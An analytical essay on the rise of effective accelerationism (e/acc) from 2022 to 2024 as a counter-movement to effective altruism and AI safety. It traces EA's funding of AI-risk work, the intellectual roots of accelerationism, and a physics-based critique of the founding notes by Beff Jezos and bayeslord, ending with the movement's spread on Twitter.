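# Effective accelerationism and techno-optimism as an organized counter-movement, 2022 to 2024

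## The dispute over AI that e/acc entered

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement whose followers want companies and researchers to develop technology, especially artificial intelligence, as fast as possible and with little or no regulation. It began in May 2022 among a few pseudonymous Twitter accounts. By early 2024 its sympathizers included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, the writer Nadia Asparouhova found the group clearer about what it opposed than what it supported. She lists its two chief adversaries as AI safety, the field concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and effective altruism (EA), the philanthropic movement that funded much of that field. She reads the name e/acc as "a jab against EA".

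A counter-movement is a movement organized to oppose the aims of another. Deciding whether e/acc was one requires evidence, because its founders also drew on ideas much older than the dispute over AI.

### Effective altruism and the money for AI risk

Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good, and then try to do it. Seventeen people chose the name on 3 December 2011, while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism, as the philosopher William MacAskill recounts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*.

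Their main tool is expected value: the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, recounts an early use of it. MacAskill argued in 2013 that a graduate could do more good by getting rich and giving the money away than by working for a charity. Suppose the donor pays for two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined. Suppose also that half of the good the graduate would have done there would have happened anyway. Earning then does 2 × 10 × 2, or 40, times as much good. Hao calls the inputs arbitrary. The conclusion became a slogan, "earn to give".

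The same arithmetic leads effective altruists to focus on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting the generations who would never be born. Effective altruists also ask whether a problem is tractable and whether others neglect it. By 2018 MacAskill could name three causes that he and others had converged on: global health, factory farming and existential risks, including rogue AI. Hao's complaint about arbitrary inputs is stronger here than in the rich donor's case, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability.

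Worry about AI predates EA. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the subject in 2005. A blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006 grew into LessWrong, the main forum of the "rationalists", an internet community devoted to clear reasoning. Technology founders tolerated and sometimes funded all this, and Asparouhova compares them to financiers who support the arts.

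Substantial funding came through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, announced that AI would be a major priority that year. He wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the cause combined "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability". He saw little status or money in the subject at the time, according to *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023), so Open Philanthropy set out to train young people who would join the leading companies and press for change from inside.

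80,000 Hours, a careers organization within EA, estimated in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst AI risks in 2020, while the industry spent billions making AI more capable. Estimates cited by Hao put funding above $100 million in each of the next two years. Sources disagree on Open Philanthropy's total. The Anchorage Daily News reported "nearly half a billion dollars" by mid-2023, while Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* gives a later running total of just over $370 million, in more than 240 grants. The newspaper may have counted student and community grants that Open Philanthropy lists under other categories, but the lower figure is safer either way.

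When e/acc accounts attacked "EA", they were attacking one wing of a movement that gave most of its money to causes other than AI. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, of which $350 million went to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, mostly in global health. According to Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, about 30% of all its funding up to then had gone to "longtermist" areas, which aim to protect the distant future and include AI among other causes.

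That wing also had few people. In December 2022 80,000 Hours raised its estimate of the number working directly on existential risk from AI from 300 to 400, with a plausible range of 200 to 1,000. According to *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI*, the increase reflected a better estimate, not real growth. The new estimate took about two days of work. Roughly three quarters of the 400 did technical research. The rest, perhaps a hundred people, worked on strategy, governance and advocacy, and e/acc would accuse them of holding back an industry.

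But their reach was greater than their numbers suggest. Open Philanthropy funded the next generation at several levels. Eleven machine learning researchers shared about $1.84 million over five years for their doctorates, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022). The Anchorage Daily News reported that student organizers could receive up to $80,000 a year, and that AI safety groups appeared on about 20 American and European campuses between early 2022 and mid-2023. Members of the EA and AI safety forums urged one another to take jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind, where they could watch and steer the work. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI with several colleagues, announced a rival company, Anthropic, and presented it as the company that put safety first. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky. To an outsider, one small network could easily seem to be funding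 the warnings about AI, writing the research and building the product.

Samuel Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made the network look even richer. He credited MacAskill with persuading him to earn money in order to give it away, and at the start of 2022 he promised that his FTX Future Fund would distribute between $100 million and $1 billion that year. He also spent tens of millions on political candidates. One of them, the first candidate effective altruists had backed as their own, lost a congressional primary in Oregon. He and other FTX employees led a $580 million investment in Anthropic. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, added his paper fortune to Moskovitz's and put the peak wealth that EA could hope to direct at nearly $50 billion.

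FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Hao writes that many people in the technology industry then dropped the EA label, though the social ties, the vocabulary and the concern with AI persisted. She presents e/acc as a "countervailing force" that EA gave rise to. The scandal may have helped e/acc grow, but it cannot explain why anyone started it, because the e/acc accounts chose their name six months before the collapse, when EA was near the height of its wealth.

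EA drew criticism from more than one side. Timnit Gebru, formerly co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told Anchorage Daily News that talk of rogue AI had "hijacked" the conversation and drawn attention from harms already under way, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that both present and speculative harms come from AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended, and that his organization chose to work on the speculative kind because others neglected it. Andreessen objected that fears of rogue AI would impede progress. Gebru also criticized e/acc, calling its founders "absolutely bonkers" when they announced themselves.

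### Accelerationism before e/acc

The other half of the name, accelerationism, has a separate history. It refers to a family of theories holding that the forces of capitalism and technology should be sped up rather than restrained. Most accounts begin with *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might lead further into the market and, borrowing from Nietzsche, proposed to "accelerate the process".

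In the 1990s Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, took up the idea with a group of staff and students called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. They mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction, cybernetics and jungle music. They described capitalism as revolutionizing itself until it reaches a technological singularity, when artificial intelligence overtakes and eliminates humanity. Mark Fisher, a member, later called the group's outlook a "celebration of the irrelevance of human agency". The unit broke up by the early 2000s. The word "accelerationism" caught on only in 2010, when the critic Benjamin Noys used it to criticize the French thinkers behind the idea.

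Left and right versions of accelerationism followed. On the left, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted to take over the technology and infrastructure that capitalism had built, automate work and move past capitalism. On the right, Land, by then living in China, rejected democracy and equality and favoured states run like companies by a chief executive, as a way to bring on the singularity. Their readers on Twitter labelled themselves l/acc for the left, r/acc for the right, and u/acc for "unconditional" accelerationists, who doubted that any politics could steer the process. The tag e/acc follows the same pattern. It looked stale to people who had watched the earlier debates, and the political scientist Samo Burja said in 2022 that accelerationism was by now "just a buzzword".

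Far-right extremists also use the word "accelerationism", but they mean racial violence that they hope will bring down society and clear the way for a white ethnostate. E/acc shares none of that programme.

### Older arguments for technology

Much of what e/acc followers would say about growth, markets and human expansion had circulated in California since the late 1980s. The Extropians, a circle around the philosopher Max More and the magazine *Extropy*, looked forward to longer lives, enhanced minds and settlement of space. They trusted markets to achieve these goals and resisted attempts to hold technology back. Their name came from the opposite of entropy, the physical measure of disorder. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Nick Bostrom all wrote on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* became standard reading on AI risk. The groups that came to fear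 and to champion advanced AI therefore share some intellectual origins, which is one reason the critics Gebru and Émile Torres later put both under the label TESCREAL.

A second source was economic. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the American economy had used up its easy gains and that living standards had grown more slowly since the early 1970s. In *Zero to One* (2014), the investor Peter Thiel argued that Silicon Valley had too few "definite" optimists, who have a picture of the future and work to build it, and was full of "indefinite" ones, who expected to profit from a better future without designing it. To anyone who accepts the stagnation thesis, caution looks harmful, because each delay adds to a loss that has been growing for fifty years. The argument applies awkwardly to AI, however, because Cowen and Thiel were complaining about fields that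 had slowed down, and AI was speeding up.

These ideas found more readers after 2016, when the American presidential election turned much of the public and many politicians against the large technology companies. Asparouhova describes an industry that lost its sense of identity and split into factions. Some engineers took up the harms of social media. Others read Land and the neoreactionary blogger Mencius Moldbug, who wanted a return to monarchy. A third group concluded that America had stopped valuing invention. Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, gave this group a programme in their 2019 *Atlantic* article, "We Need a New Science of Progress", which called for research into how societies come to innovate and grow richer. Progress studies, the movement that formed around the article, produced think-tank work on housing, clean energy and science funding.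 Its members generally wanted to repair institutions, while e/acc accounts were more inclined to mock them.

Andreessen published his essay "It's Time to Build" in April 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic. America had run short of masks, tests and ventilators, and he saw the same failure in its housing, schools, factories and transport. He argued that the country had the money and knowledge to build but lacked the will, and that established interests blocked newcomers. He challenged the political right to back new industries even against incumbents, and the left to prove that public services could build too. The essay does not address the dispute over AI safety, but Andreessen was already expressing his impatience with obstacles two years before e/acc had a name.

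These writers share an attitude usually called techno-optimism, the view that technology is the main source of human welfare and can solve most problems. The philosopher John Danaher examined it more carefully in 2022, in "Techno-optimism: an analysis, an evaluation and a modest defence". He defines a techno-optimist as someone who believes that good wins out over bad in the world and that technology does much to bring this about. Danaher thinks strong versions are hard to justify, largely because nobody can foresee how technologies will develop. He defends only a modest version, which rests on what people choose to do with technology.

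His definition is demanding because it excludes someone who firmly expects technology to make the world much better but has no opinion on whether good will outweigh bad overall. Most people would still call her an optimist. Under a looser test, a person is an optimist about a technology if she thinks its arrival is preferable to things as they are, given all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. By that test, someone who gives AI an 80% chance of improving life and a 20% chance of ending it is not an optimist about AI, even though she expects a good outcome.

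Many effective altruists held roughly this view. Gabriel Mukobi, who organized Stanford's AI safety group, told fellow students that success could bring "an amazing world free from diseases, poverty, and suffering" and that failure could bring extinction, the Anchorage Daily News reported. He and an e/acc follower could agree about almost everything technology had done so far, but they would disagree about how likely disaster was and whether slowing AI development would make it less likely.

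### Dates

- **May 2022:** the pseudonymous account "Beff Jezos" announces effective accelerationism on Twitter.
- **November 2022:** FTX collapses, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **May 2023:** the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.16 million the previous November according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022), publishes a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind among the signatories.
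- **October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI that requires developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government.

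## The founding doctrine and its argument from physics

E/acc's founders set out their ideas in two Substack posts about six weeks apart. Someone writing as "swarthy" (@zestular on Twitter) published the first on 31 May 2022, while a few Twitter users took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys", according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. The New Atlantis reports that Beff Jezos, in his own announcement, described e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Despite the joking, swarthy defined the idea at length and denied that it was the same as effective altruism or right-wing accelerationism.

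Studio Dirt describes an early e/acc manifesto that is probably this post. Its writer calls the universe "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands" and expects markets and technology to develop beyond human understanding. The writer says people should respond by building systems of stewardship, so that consciousness survives in whatever form it takes. This gives humans a role as guardians, which becomes smaller in the second post.

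Jezos and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022. They present the text as "quickly put together" notes in point form, so nobody should expect the rigour of a scientific paper. But they also call it a first-principles account based on physics, and they use that physics to draw large conclusions about markets, regulation and the future of humanity.

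### From matter to markets

Jezos and bayeslord begin their argument with the origin of life, citing the physicist Jeremy England for "dissipative adaptation", a process in which matter rearranges itself so that it captures energy from its surroundings. Free energy is energy that can do work, such as the energy in sunlight or sugar, and anything that uses it up produces entropy, or disorder. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. They think life replicates because more copies use up free energy faster, and they treat evolution as a special case of the same principle.

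Jezos and bayeslord next describe intelligence as a faster form of the adaptation that natural selection produces, since an intelligent animal can find a new source of food in an afternoon rather than over generations. They expect consciousness to appear once intelligence passes some threshold of scale and complexity. In their account, individuals then combine into "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete for resources, and capitalism directs those resources toward the ones that are useful to civilization. They call capitalism "a form of intelligence" for this reason, and credit Nick Land with a similar view.

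Jezos and bayeslord object to central control because they think planners rely on simple models of society and usually foresee only the first one or two rounds of consequences. In their account, societies are also chaotic, so small errors grow. Information degrades on its way up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top damages everything below. They think even total surveillance would not solve the problem, because no model simple enough for people to understand could capture the whole system. Planners therefore try to simplify society itself by suppressing variance, the range of things that people and companies try. This may work for a time, but a system that keeps adapting will eventually outperform one that has stopped. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that governments should let the market discover what a new technology is good for.

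The two writers then advise e/acc's followers to help the process accelerate, have "faith" in it, and follow the "will of the universe" toward what they call the technocapital singularity. They describe this singularity as the limit that the process of adaptation approaches.

Some followers go further and embrace post-humanism, the view that intelligence need not stay in biological humans and may rightly pass to machines. The notes attribute this view only to "parts of e/acc", Jezos among them. Jezos and bayeslord argue that intelligence will have to move into other materials because most free energy lies outside the solar system and biological bodies are poorly suited to going there. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth was at the centre of the universe, and add that humans would not exist if earlier species had been afraid of evolving.

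Neither comparison proves much. Astronomers could correct the belief that the Sun circles the Earth because it was a factual mistake, but wanting one's children and grandchildren to survive is a preference, which no observation can show to be false. The evolutionary comparison shows that humans gained from replacing their ancestors, not that the ancestors gained.

Jezos and bayeslord address the fear that a future of machines might contain a great deal of intelligence and no experience. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that acts intelligently but feels nothing. Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry, arguing that zombies would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" and would lose out to conscious competitors. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim about consciousness. If consciousness comes automatically with enough intelligence, there can be no highly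 intelligent zombies to outcompete. If it does not, it may use energy without improving performance, and competition would then remove it. They give no argument that experience helps a system compete, and if they are wrong, the universe could have nobody in it to enjoy the results.

### The Crooks relation and England's bound

The physics behind the notes deals with a familiar asymmetry. A cell divides into two, but nobody sees two cells merge back into one and return the leftover material to the broth as food. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks published an exact relation between how hard a process is to reverse and how much energy it wastes:

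P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[β(W − ΔF)]

Suppose a researcher repeatedly pulls open a folded molecule in warm water. The work W varies from pull to pull because water molecules jostle the apparatus. P_F(W) is the probability density for a pull to take work W, and P_R(−W) is the probability density for the reverse process, in which the molecule folds up again, to give back the same amount. ΔF is the difference in free energy between the open and folded states, which equals the work an infinitely slow pull would take. β is 1/(k_B T), where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

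If W equals ΔF, the pull wastes no work and its reverse is just as likely. If the pull wastes 10 k_B T of work, it is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. The relation therefore compares a process with its reversal and does not rank one kind of future against another.

Jezos and bayeslord attribute their principle to the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No theorem has that name. The phrase combines three results: the Crooks relation; the Jarzynski equality, which follows from it by averaging exp(−βW) over all the pulls; and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which connects a system's response to a small push with its random jitter when left alone. The mistake is embarrassing for writers who claim to start from first principles, but it does not make their argument fail, because the three results are related and the intended meaning is clear enough.

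England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied the same reasoning to things that copy themselves. He compared the chance that one replicator becomes two with the chance that the new copy turns back into what it came from. The entropy that copying produces must be at least the logarithm of the ratio between those chances. For a population that grows as n(t) = n(0)e^((g − δ)t), this gives:

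Δs_tot ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here n(t) is the number of replicators at time t, g is the rate at which each one makes copies, and δ is the rate at which each one reverts to the exact ingredients that formed it. Δs_tot is the total entropy produced per copy, in units of k_B. It equals Δs_int + βΔq, where Δs_int is the change in entropy inside the system and Δq is the heat released to the surroundings.

England (2012), a preprint of the paper, gives examples, including an RNA molecule that doubles every hour and has a half-life of four years. By his estimate, copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The chemical reaction supplies about 10, so the molecule can replicate. DNA lasts far longer, some 30 million years by his figures, which makes copying it harder to reverse. Copying it at the same speed would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction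 can provide, so DNA could not replicate this way at that rate.

The bound rules out certain combinations of speed, durability and waste heat, but it gives no reason to prefer any of the remaining combinations. England calculated in the preprint that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat, and he himself found this efficiency remarkable. His later figures imply about five times the minimum. Jezos and bayeslord treat the minimum as a target when they call faster production of entropy "more optimal".

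Awkwardly for a movement named after acceleration, the bound also depends only on the ratio of g to δ, so a replicator that copies itself and decays a thousand times faster than another has the same minimum.

Even this reading may credit the bound with too much. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extended it from a single replicator to a population of n and obtained:

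σ_rep ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n

The entropy produced in making one replicator, σ_rep, is finite, but ln n keeps growing as the population does, so no real replicator could satisfy the inequality at every population size. Kolchinsky traces the contradiction to the assumption that each replicator both copies itself and reverts to its ingredients at a constant rate. Suppose a molecule X turns an ingredient A into a second X. The reverse reaction needs two X molecules to meet, and such meetings happen four times as often when the population doubles, so the rate of reversion per molecule cannot be constant.

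Real replicators can decay at a fixed rate by breaking down into waste, but this process is separate from copying, and no general law connects the two rates. England had assumed that breakdown into waste is always faster than true reversion. Kolchinsky cites RNA experiments in which reversion took about a minute per building block, while ordinary breakdown took about four years.

Kolchinsky also put the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into England's formula and got a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division. England estimated that a dividing cell actually produces 330 billion units, tens of billions of times that minimum. Because the limit is so far below what cells actually produce, it can hardly explain how bacteria grow, let alone how economies grow.

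Kolchinsky accepts the general link between entropy and irreversibility. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives England's underlying relation using deterministic dynamics instead of random ones. The dispute is over what follows for growing populations, which is the part e/acc's argument depends on.

### Dissipative adaptation on a larger scale

The notes rely most on a later paper by England, "Statistical Physics of Adaptation", about systems that an outside force keeps supplying with energy. "The predictive power of dissipative adaptation", a long critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics and examines how far it applies. England's equation compares the chances of two possible end states using four terms: how close each state is to equilibrium with its surroundings, how easily the change could run backwards, how much energy the system dissipates on average along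 the way, and how much that dissipation varies from one path to another. All else being equal, a state that involves more dissipation is more likely. Jezos and bayeslord keep only the term for average dissipation.

The omitted terms can decide the outcome. Sunlight that falls on a tree ends up as heat, but so does sunlight that falls on bare ground, so the tree adds almost nothing to the total dissipation. Mercury is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, so it absorbs and gives off roughly as much solar energy, yet it is lifeless. Whether life arises depends on chemistry and temperature, which scientists have to study directly. According to the critique, the equation is correct but saves them none of this work.

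Another problem with talk of the universe's will is that England's result applies to a system that receives energy from outside, and as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole receives none. Life also produces relatively little entropy. Black holes hold far more entropy than all the stars do, and throwing a vat of nutrients into one would produce more entropy than feeding the nutrients to bacteria.

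A defender could fairly object that nobody in e/acc wants to be thrown into a black hole, but this objection reveals a change of wording in the notes. Near the beginning, Jezos and bayeslord claim that the universe favours matter that turns free energy into *entropy*. By the time they reach the "will of the universe", they write of turning free energy into *utility* instead. Physicists can measure entropy. Utility is the only one of the two that anybody has reason to care about, but the notes do not define it and it appears in none of the equations.

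The notes also fail to distinguish between whether a reaction is favourable and how fast it happens. Thermodynamics determines which way a reaction can go, but not its rate, which is the subject of kinetics. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature and pressure, yet diamonds last longer than any human timescale because turning into graphite requires passing through a high-energy intermediate state. A lifeless planet might likewise never reach a living state that the equation favours. When chemists speed up a reaction that releases energy, they try to keep it under control, because it can explode if it runs too fast.

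Molly White is harsher in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. She thinks the scientific vocabulary is there to win over technologists who trust anything that sounds like science. That may describe part of its appeal, but it is a doubtful account of Jezos's motives. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, whose company, Extropic, is trying to build AI hardware that uses out-of-equilibrium thermodynamics. He seems to take the physics seriously, but the physics still does not support the policies.

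### Fisher's theorem and the case for variance

Jezos and bayeslord use biology to argue that competition works better than control. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. As they state it, average fitness in a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness means the number of offspring an organism leaves. In the simplest case, with two types that breed true, the gain in average fitness in one generation is the variance in fitness divided by the mean.

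Suppose the two types are equally common and have fitness 1.0 and 1.2. The mean is 1.1, and each type lies 0.1 from it, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. After one generation the fitter type makes up about 54.5% of the population, and mean fitness has risen by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. If the fitness values are instead 0.9 and 1.3, the mean is still 1.1, but the variance is 0.04 and the gain is about 0.036. Doubling the spread makes improvement four times as fast, which is why the theorem appeals to people who want more experiments and fewer rules.

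After 20 generations in the example's first case, the fitter type makes up over 97% of the population and the variance has fallen from 0.01 to about 0.001. Selection uses up the differences it works on, and improvement stops unless something supplies new ones. In markets, a winner may reduce variance by buying its rivals or shutting them out. A government can increase variance by breaking up a monopoly or making a dominant company open its systems to competitors, which is the sort of intervention from above that the notes condemn. Rules that raise the cost of entry reduce variance, so Fisher's theorem supports no general conclusion about regulation.

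Fitness is also hard to define outside biology. For a company it might be revenue growth, survival, or the number of imitators. For an AI system it might be the number of copies running, or the computing power that people devote to it. These measures can conflict. Companies also change strategy over time, so they do not "breed true" in the way the calculation requires. Jezos has nonetheless used growth as a measure of worth. In a tweet quoted by Mother Jones, he called charitable giving "a waste" because a charity, unlike a corporation, is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism". By that standard, a vaccination programme would count as a failure if it eliminated a disease and then closed down.

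Fitness, however it is measured, depends on copies or growth and not on whether anyone benefits. A virus that spreads easily is very fit, and so is a phone app that people cannot put down but wish they had never installed. The LessWrong critique gives the extreme case of a mindless machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Selection would favour such a machine if it copied itself faster than people reproduced.

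Defenders of markets can rightly answer part of this by saying that a company usually has to sell something people want, so success in a market tracks human benefit much better than success in the wild does. The link is weaker where a company can pollute, create a habit or crush its rivals, and it depends on humans being the customers. In the future that post-humanists hope for, machines would own resources and trade with one another, so a firm could flourish without selling anything to a person.

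The general case for experiment over planning does not depend on Fisher. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central authority could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and that prices let people act on it anyway. Much of what Jezos and bayeslord write about planners is a version of this argument, and it is the most persuasive part of the notes. Their appeal to chaos helps them less, because if society is too chaotic for a regulator to predict a rule's effects, it is also too chaotic for anyone to promise that things will go well without the rule.

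Higher variance also has a downside. In the second example, the spread widened partly because one type became worse. That is tolerable when failures are small and separate. If a hundred companies each take a 5% risk of ruin, about five fail and the rest learn from it. But the theorem concerns populations of competitors, and there is only one human civilization, so if a technology with a 5% risk of ruining everybody did so, nobody would be left to learn from it.

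Jezos and bayeslord like the idea of "network states", communities that form online and acquire their own government, because these could compete for members and capital until several good models emerged. They also suggest settling other planets, which would separate these experiments further. Network states and planetary settlements would make failure easier to survive, but only once they exist, and e/acc's followers want faster AI development now.

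### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics were sound and the universe did tend toward larger and more intelligent civilizations, Jezos and bayeslord would still need a reason why people should help it along. Philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that no description of how things are entails how they ought to be. In a comment on the notes, one reader illustrated this with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil. The LessWrong critique adds that nature long had a "penchant for infant death", which nobody took as guidance, and that a person who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. Encouraging the process is pointless if it is as certain as gravity, and if people can resist it, they are entitled to ask whether they should.

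One reply is to treat the goal as a value that e/acc's followers have chosen: life and intelligence are good, and more of them would be better. The cancer story is then no longer a problem, since people who value life do not have to approve of everything nature does. The notes sometimes read this way, as in the remark that clinging to the human form is counter-productive "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". This position is respectable, but it no longer depends on thermodynamics. Many people would also reject the value once they heard that, by this standard, a universe full of machines and empty of people could be very good.

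Others largely accept the "will of the universe". The futurist Giulio Prisco, in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), agrees that people should align themselves with it and will eventually need new bodies to spread through space. He sees in e/acc the spirit of the Extropians, whose mailing list he discovered in the 1990s. He is more reserved about the physics, and suspects that explaining life and consciousness will take new theories, perhaps very different from today's. He also approves of Verdon's remark that e/acc is a framework anyone can "fork", as programmers do when they copy software and develop it in their own way. A follower can therefore keep the trust in markets and discard the thermodynamics, which makes the movement hard to refute as a whole but also implies that the physics was never its foundation.

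Jezos and bayeslord also argue that opposition is futile, a claim that needs no moral premise. They say more intelligent systems are "naturally statistically favored" because they give an advantage to whoever uses them, so a society that holds back will fall behind one that does not. Someone who dislikes where this leads might still join in to avoid losing influence over the result.

This is a claim about rivalry between companies and states, so the evidence for it has to come from how they behave. They have sometimes held back from using a technology. Many governments prohibit human reproductive cloning, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned child in the quarter-century since scientists cloned a sheep. Cloning offers little profit or power, which makes it easier to give up than nuclear weapons, which bring an enormous military advantage. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons,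 though many more have had the means to build them. Treaties, inspections and the scarcity of bomb material all contributed to limiting their spread. The largest AI models also depend on a scarce resource, because training them takes huge numbers of specialized chips that only a few companies can make.

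## How a few pseudonymous accounts became a recognized camp

E/acc's founders met on Twitter Spaces, a feature for live public voice conversations. Many of them worked for large technology companies and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble with their employers. The New Atlantis places their first conversations in the early days of the Covid pandemic, which is slightly too early, since Twitter began testing Spaces only in December 2020. The Free Press, an online newspaper, starts the story in May 2022, when Beff Jezos and bayeslord hosted a late-night Space about technological progress. Both versions can be right if the founders had been talking for a year or more before they named their ideas.

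bayeslord later remembered only five or ten people listening, perhaps twenty, at three or four in the morning. He said that over a month or two he and Jezos worked out a set of beliefs that many people already held but had no word for, and put a "joke label" on it. Jezos thought a friend he called Zesty came up with the name, presumably the @zestular who published the first e/acc post. By early 2023 Zesty had stopped tweeting, and bayeslord described him as being in an "off-cycle".

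These recollections come from *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, a paraphrase on diyhpl.us that an audience member typed during a later Space. Quotations from it may not be the speakers' exact words.

The Substack posts of May and July 2022 gave the group something to link to. The second included a four-line "in a nutshell" summary that ended with the word "accelerate" in spaced-out capitals. People could share the summary without reading the thermodynamics. Will DePue, who worked at OpenAI, designed a logo in the shape of an exponential curve. The movement also acquired a flag and an online shop, which Jezos ran.

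### Why the ideas stayed vague

bayeslord had a theory about why the label spread. According to the attendee's paraphrase, he said that he and Jezos were busy people who did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong. They published their principles and left sympathizers to recognize them. This made the ideas hard for outsiders to read, and he thought it had "helped minimize the attack surface area".

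The term "attack surface" comes from computer security, where it means all the points at which an intruder could try to get in. A long argument has a much larger attack surface than a slogan, because a critic can challenge any of its premises. bayeslord believed that e/acc survived its early days because it gave critics so little to challenge.

Supporters of e/acc disagreed about what it meant. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, told Io Dodds in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that people who build AI are acting in line with the "fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe". The venture capitalist Nick Davidov told Dodds that he cared about solving present problems. Augustus Doricko, the 23-year-old founder of a cloud-seeding company, described e/acc to The Free Press as a revolt against his generation's fixation on catastrophe, including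 climate change. Chris Prucha, co-founder of the software company Notion, saw the movement's "first physical manifestation" in GrowSF, a group that campaigns for more housing, better schools and more police in San Francisco. Of these four views, only Pandey's depends on the physics in the founding notes.

Still, bayeslord was explaining the success in hindsight, and he admitted that he and Jezos had not planned it. Most obscure Twitter philosophies are also hard to read, and they go nowhere.

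Vagueness also hurt the movement, because opponents could interpret its ideas as freely as supporters could. bayeslord eventually said he did not want to see "a single tweet" claiming that e/acc opposed work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The musician Grimes, who moves in technology circles, warned the founders in a Space in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out". She thought they were driving people at non-profits to press for regulation, according to The New Atlantis.

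### A badge that cost nothing

Anyone could join by adding "e/acc" to their Twitter profile, and nobody had the power to take the tag away. If they put it in their display name, it appeared above everything they posted, including remarks that had nothing to do with AI.

Adopting the e/acc label took no effort, so it was weak evidence of commitment. Some people used it because they had studied the notes, others because they disliked regulation or enjoyed the joke. Engineers at large companies could still hurt their standing by using it if colleagues or managers found it embarrassing. That risk fell when rich and well-known people adopted the label, since an employee was unlikely to get into much trouble for agreeing with the investors whose money the industry wanted.

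Andreessen and Garry Tan both did so in 2023. The New Atlantis also lists Prucha; Ciaran Lee, co-founder of the software company Intercom; and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official, among the technology figures drawn to e/acc, some of whom used the tag. Mother Jones adds Martin Shkreli, the former drug-company executive convicted of fraud. He was a poor fit for a movement that wanted the public to trust entrepreneurs, but e/acc had no way to exclude him.

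### The Space with Andreessen and Masad

In early March 2023 Andreessen joined Jezos and bayeslord for a long public conversation on Twitter Spaces. Amjad Masad, chief executive of the programming platform Replit, asked many of the questions. The fullest record of the event is an attendee's paraphrase. The New Atlantis quotes Jezos as saying in a Space that month that e/acc "was cooked up" when talented engineers felt crushed by bureaucracy at large technology companies. The paraphrase has the same remark in almost the same words, so the attendee seems to have followed the speakers closely, at least there. Other passages trail off or leave the speaker unidentified.

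Andreessen called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" but said he was not sure whether he counted as a full effective accelerationist, and he invited the founders to decide. He argued that society had suffered from too little change since the 1970s and that slow growth had turned politics into a fight over a fixed pie. His remedy was to accelerate as hard as possible. He asked whether that was e/acc, and Jezos agreed that it was.

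This summary does not mention entropy, machine successors or the will of the universe. Andreessen had made much the same complaint in "It's Time to Build" three years earlier, so he could join without changing his views. The founders gained a famous ally, and he reached a younger and funnier audience.

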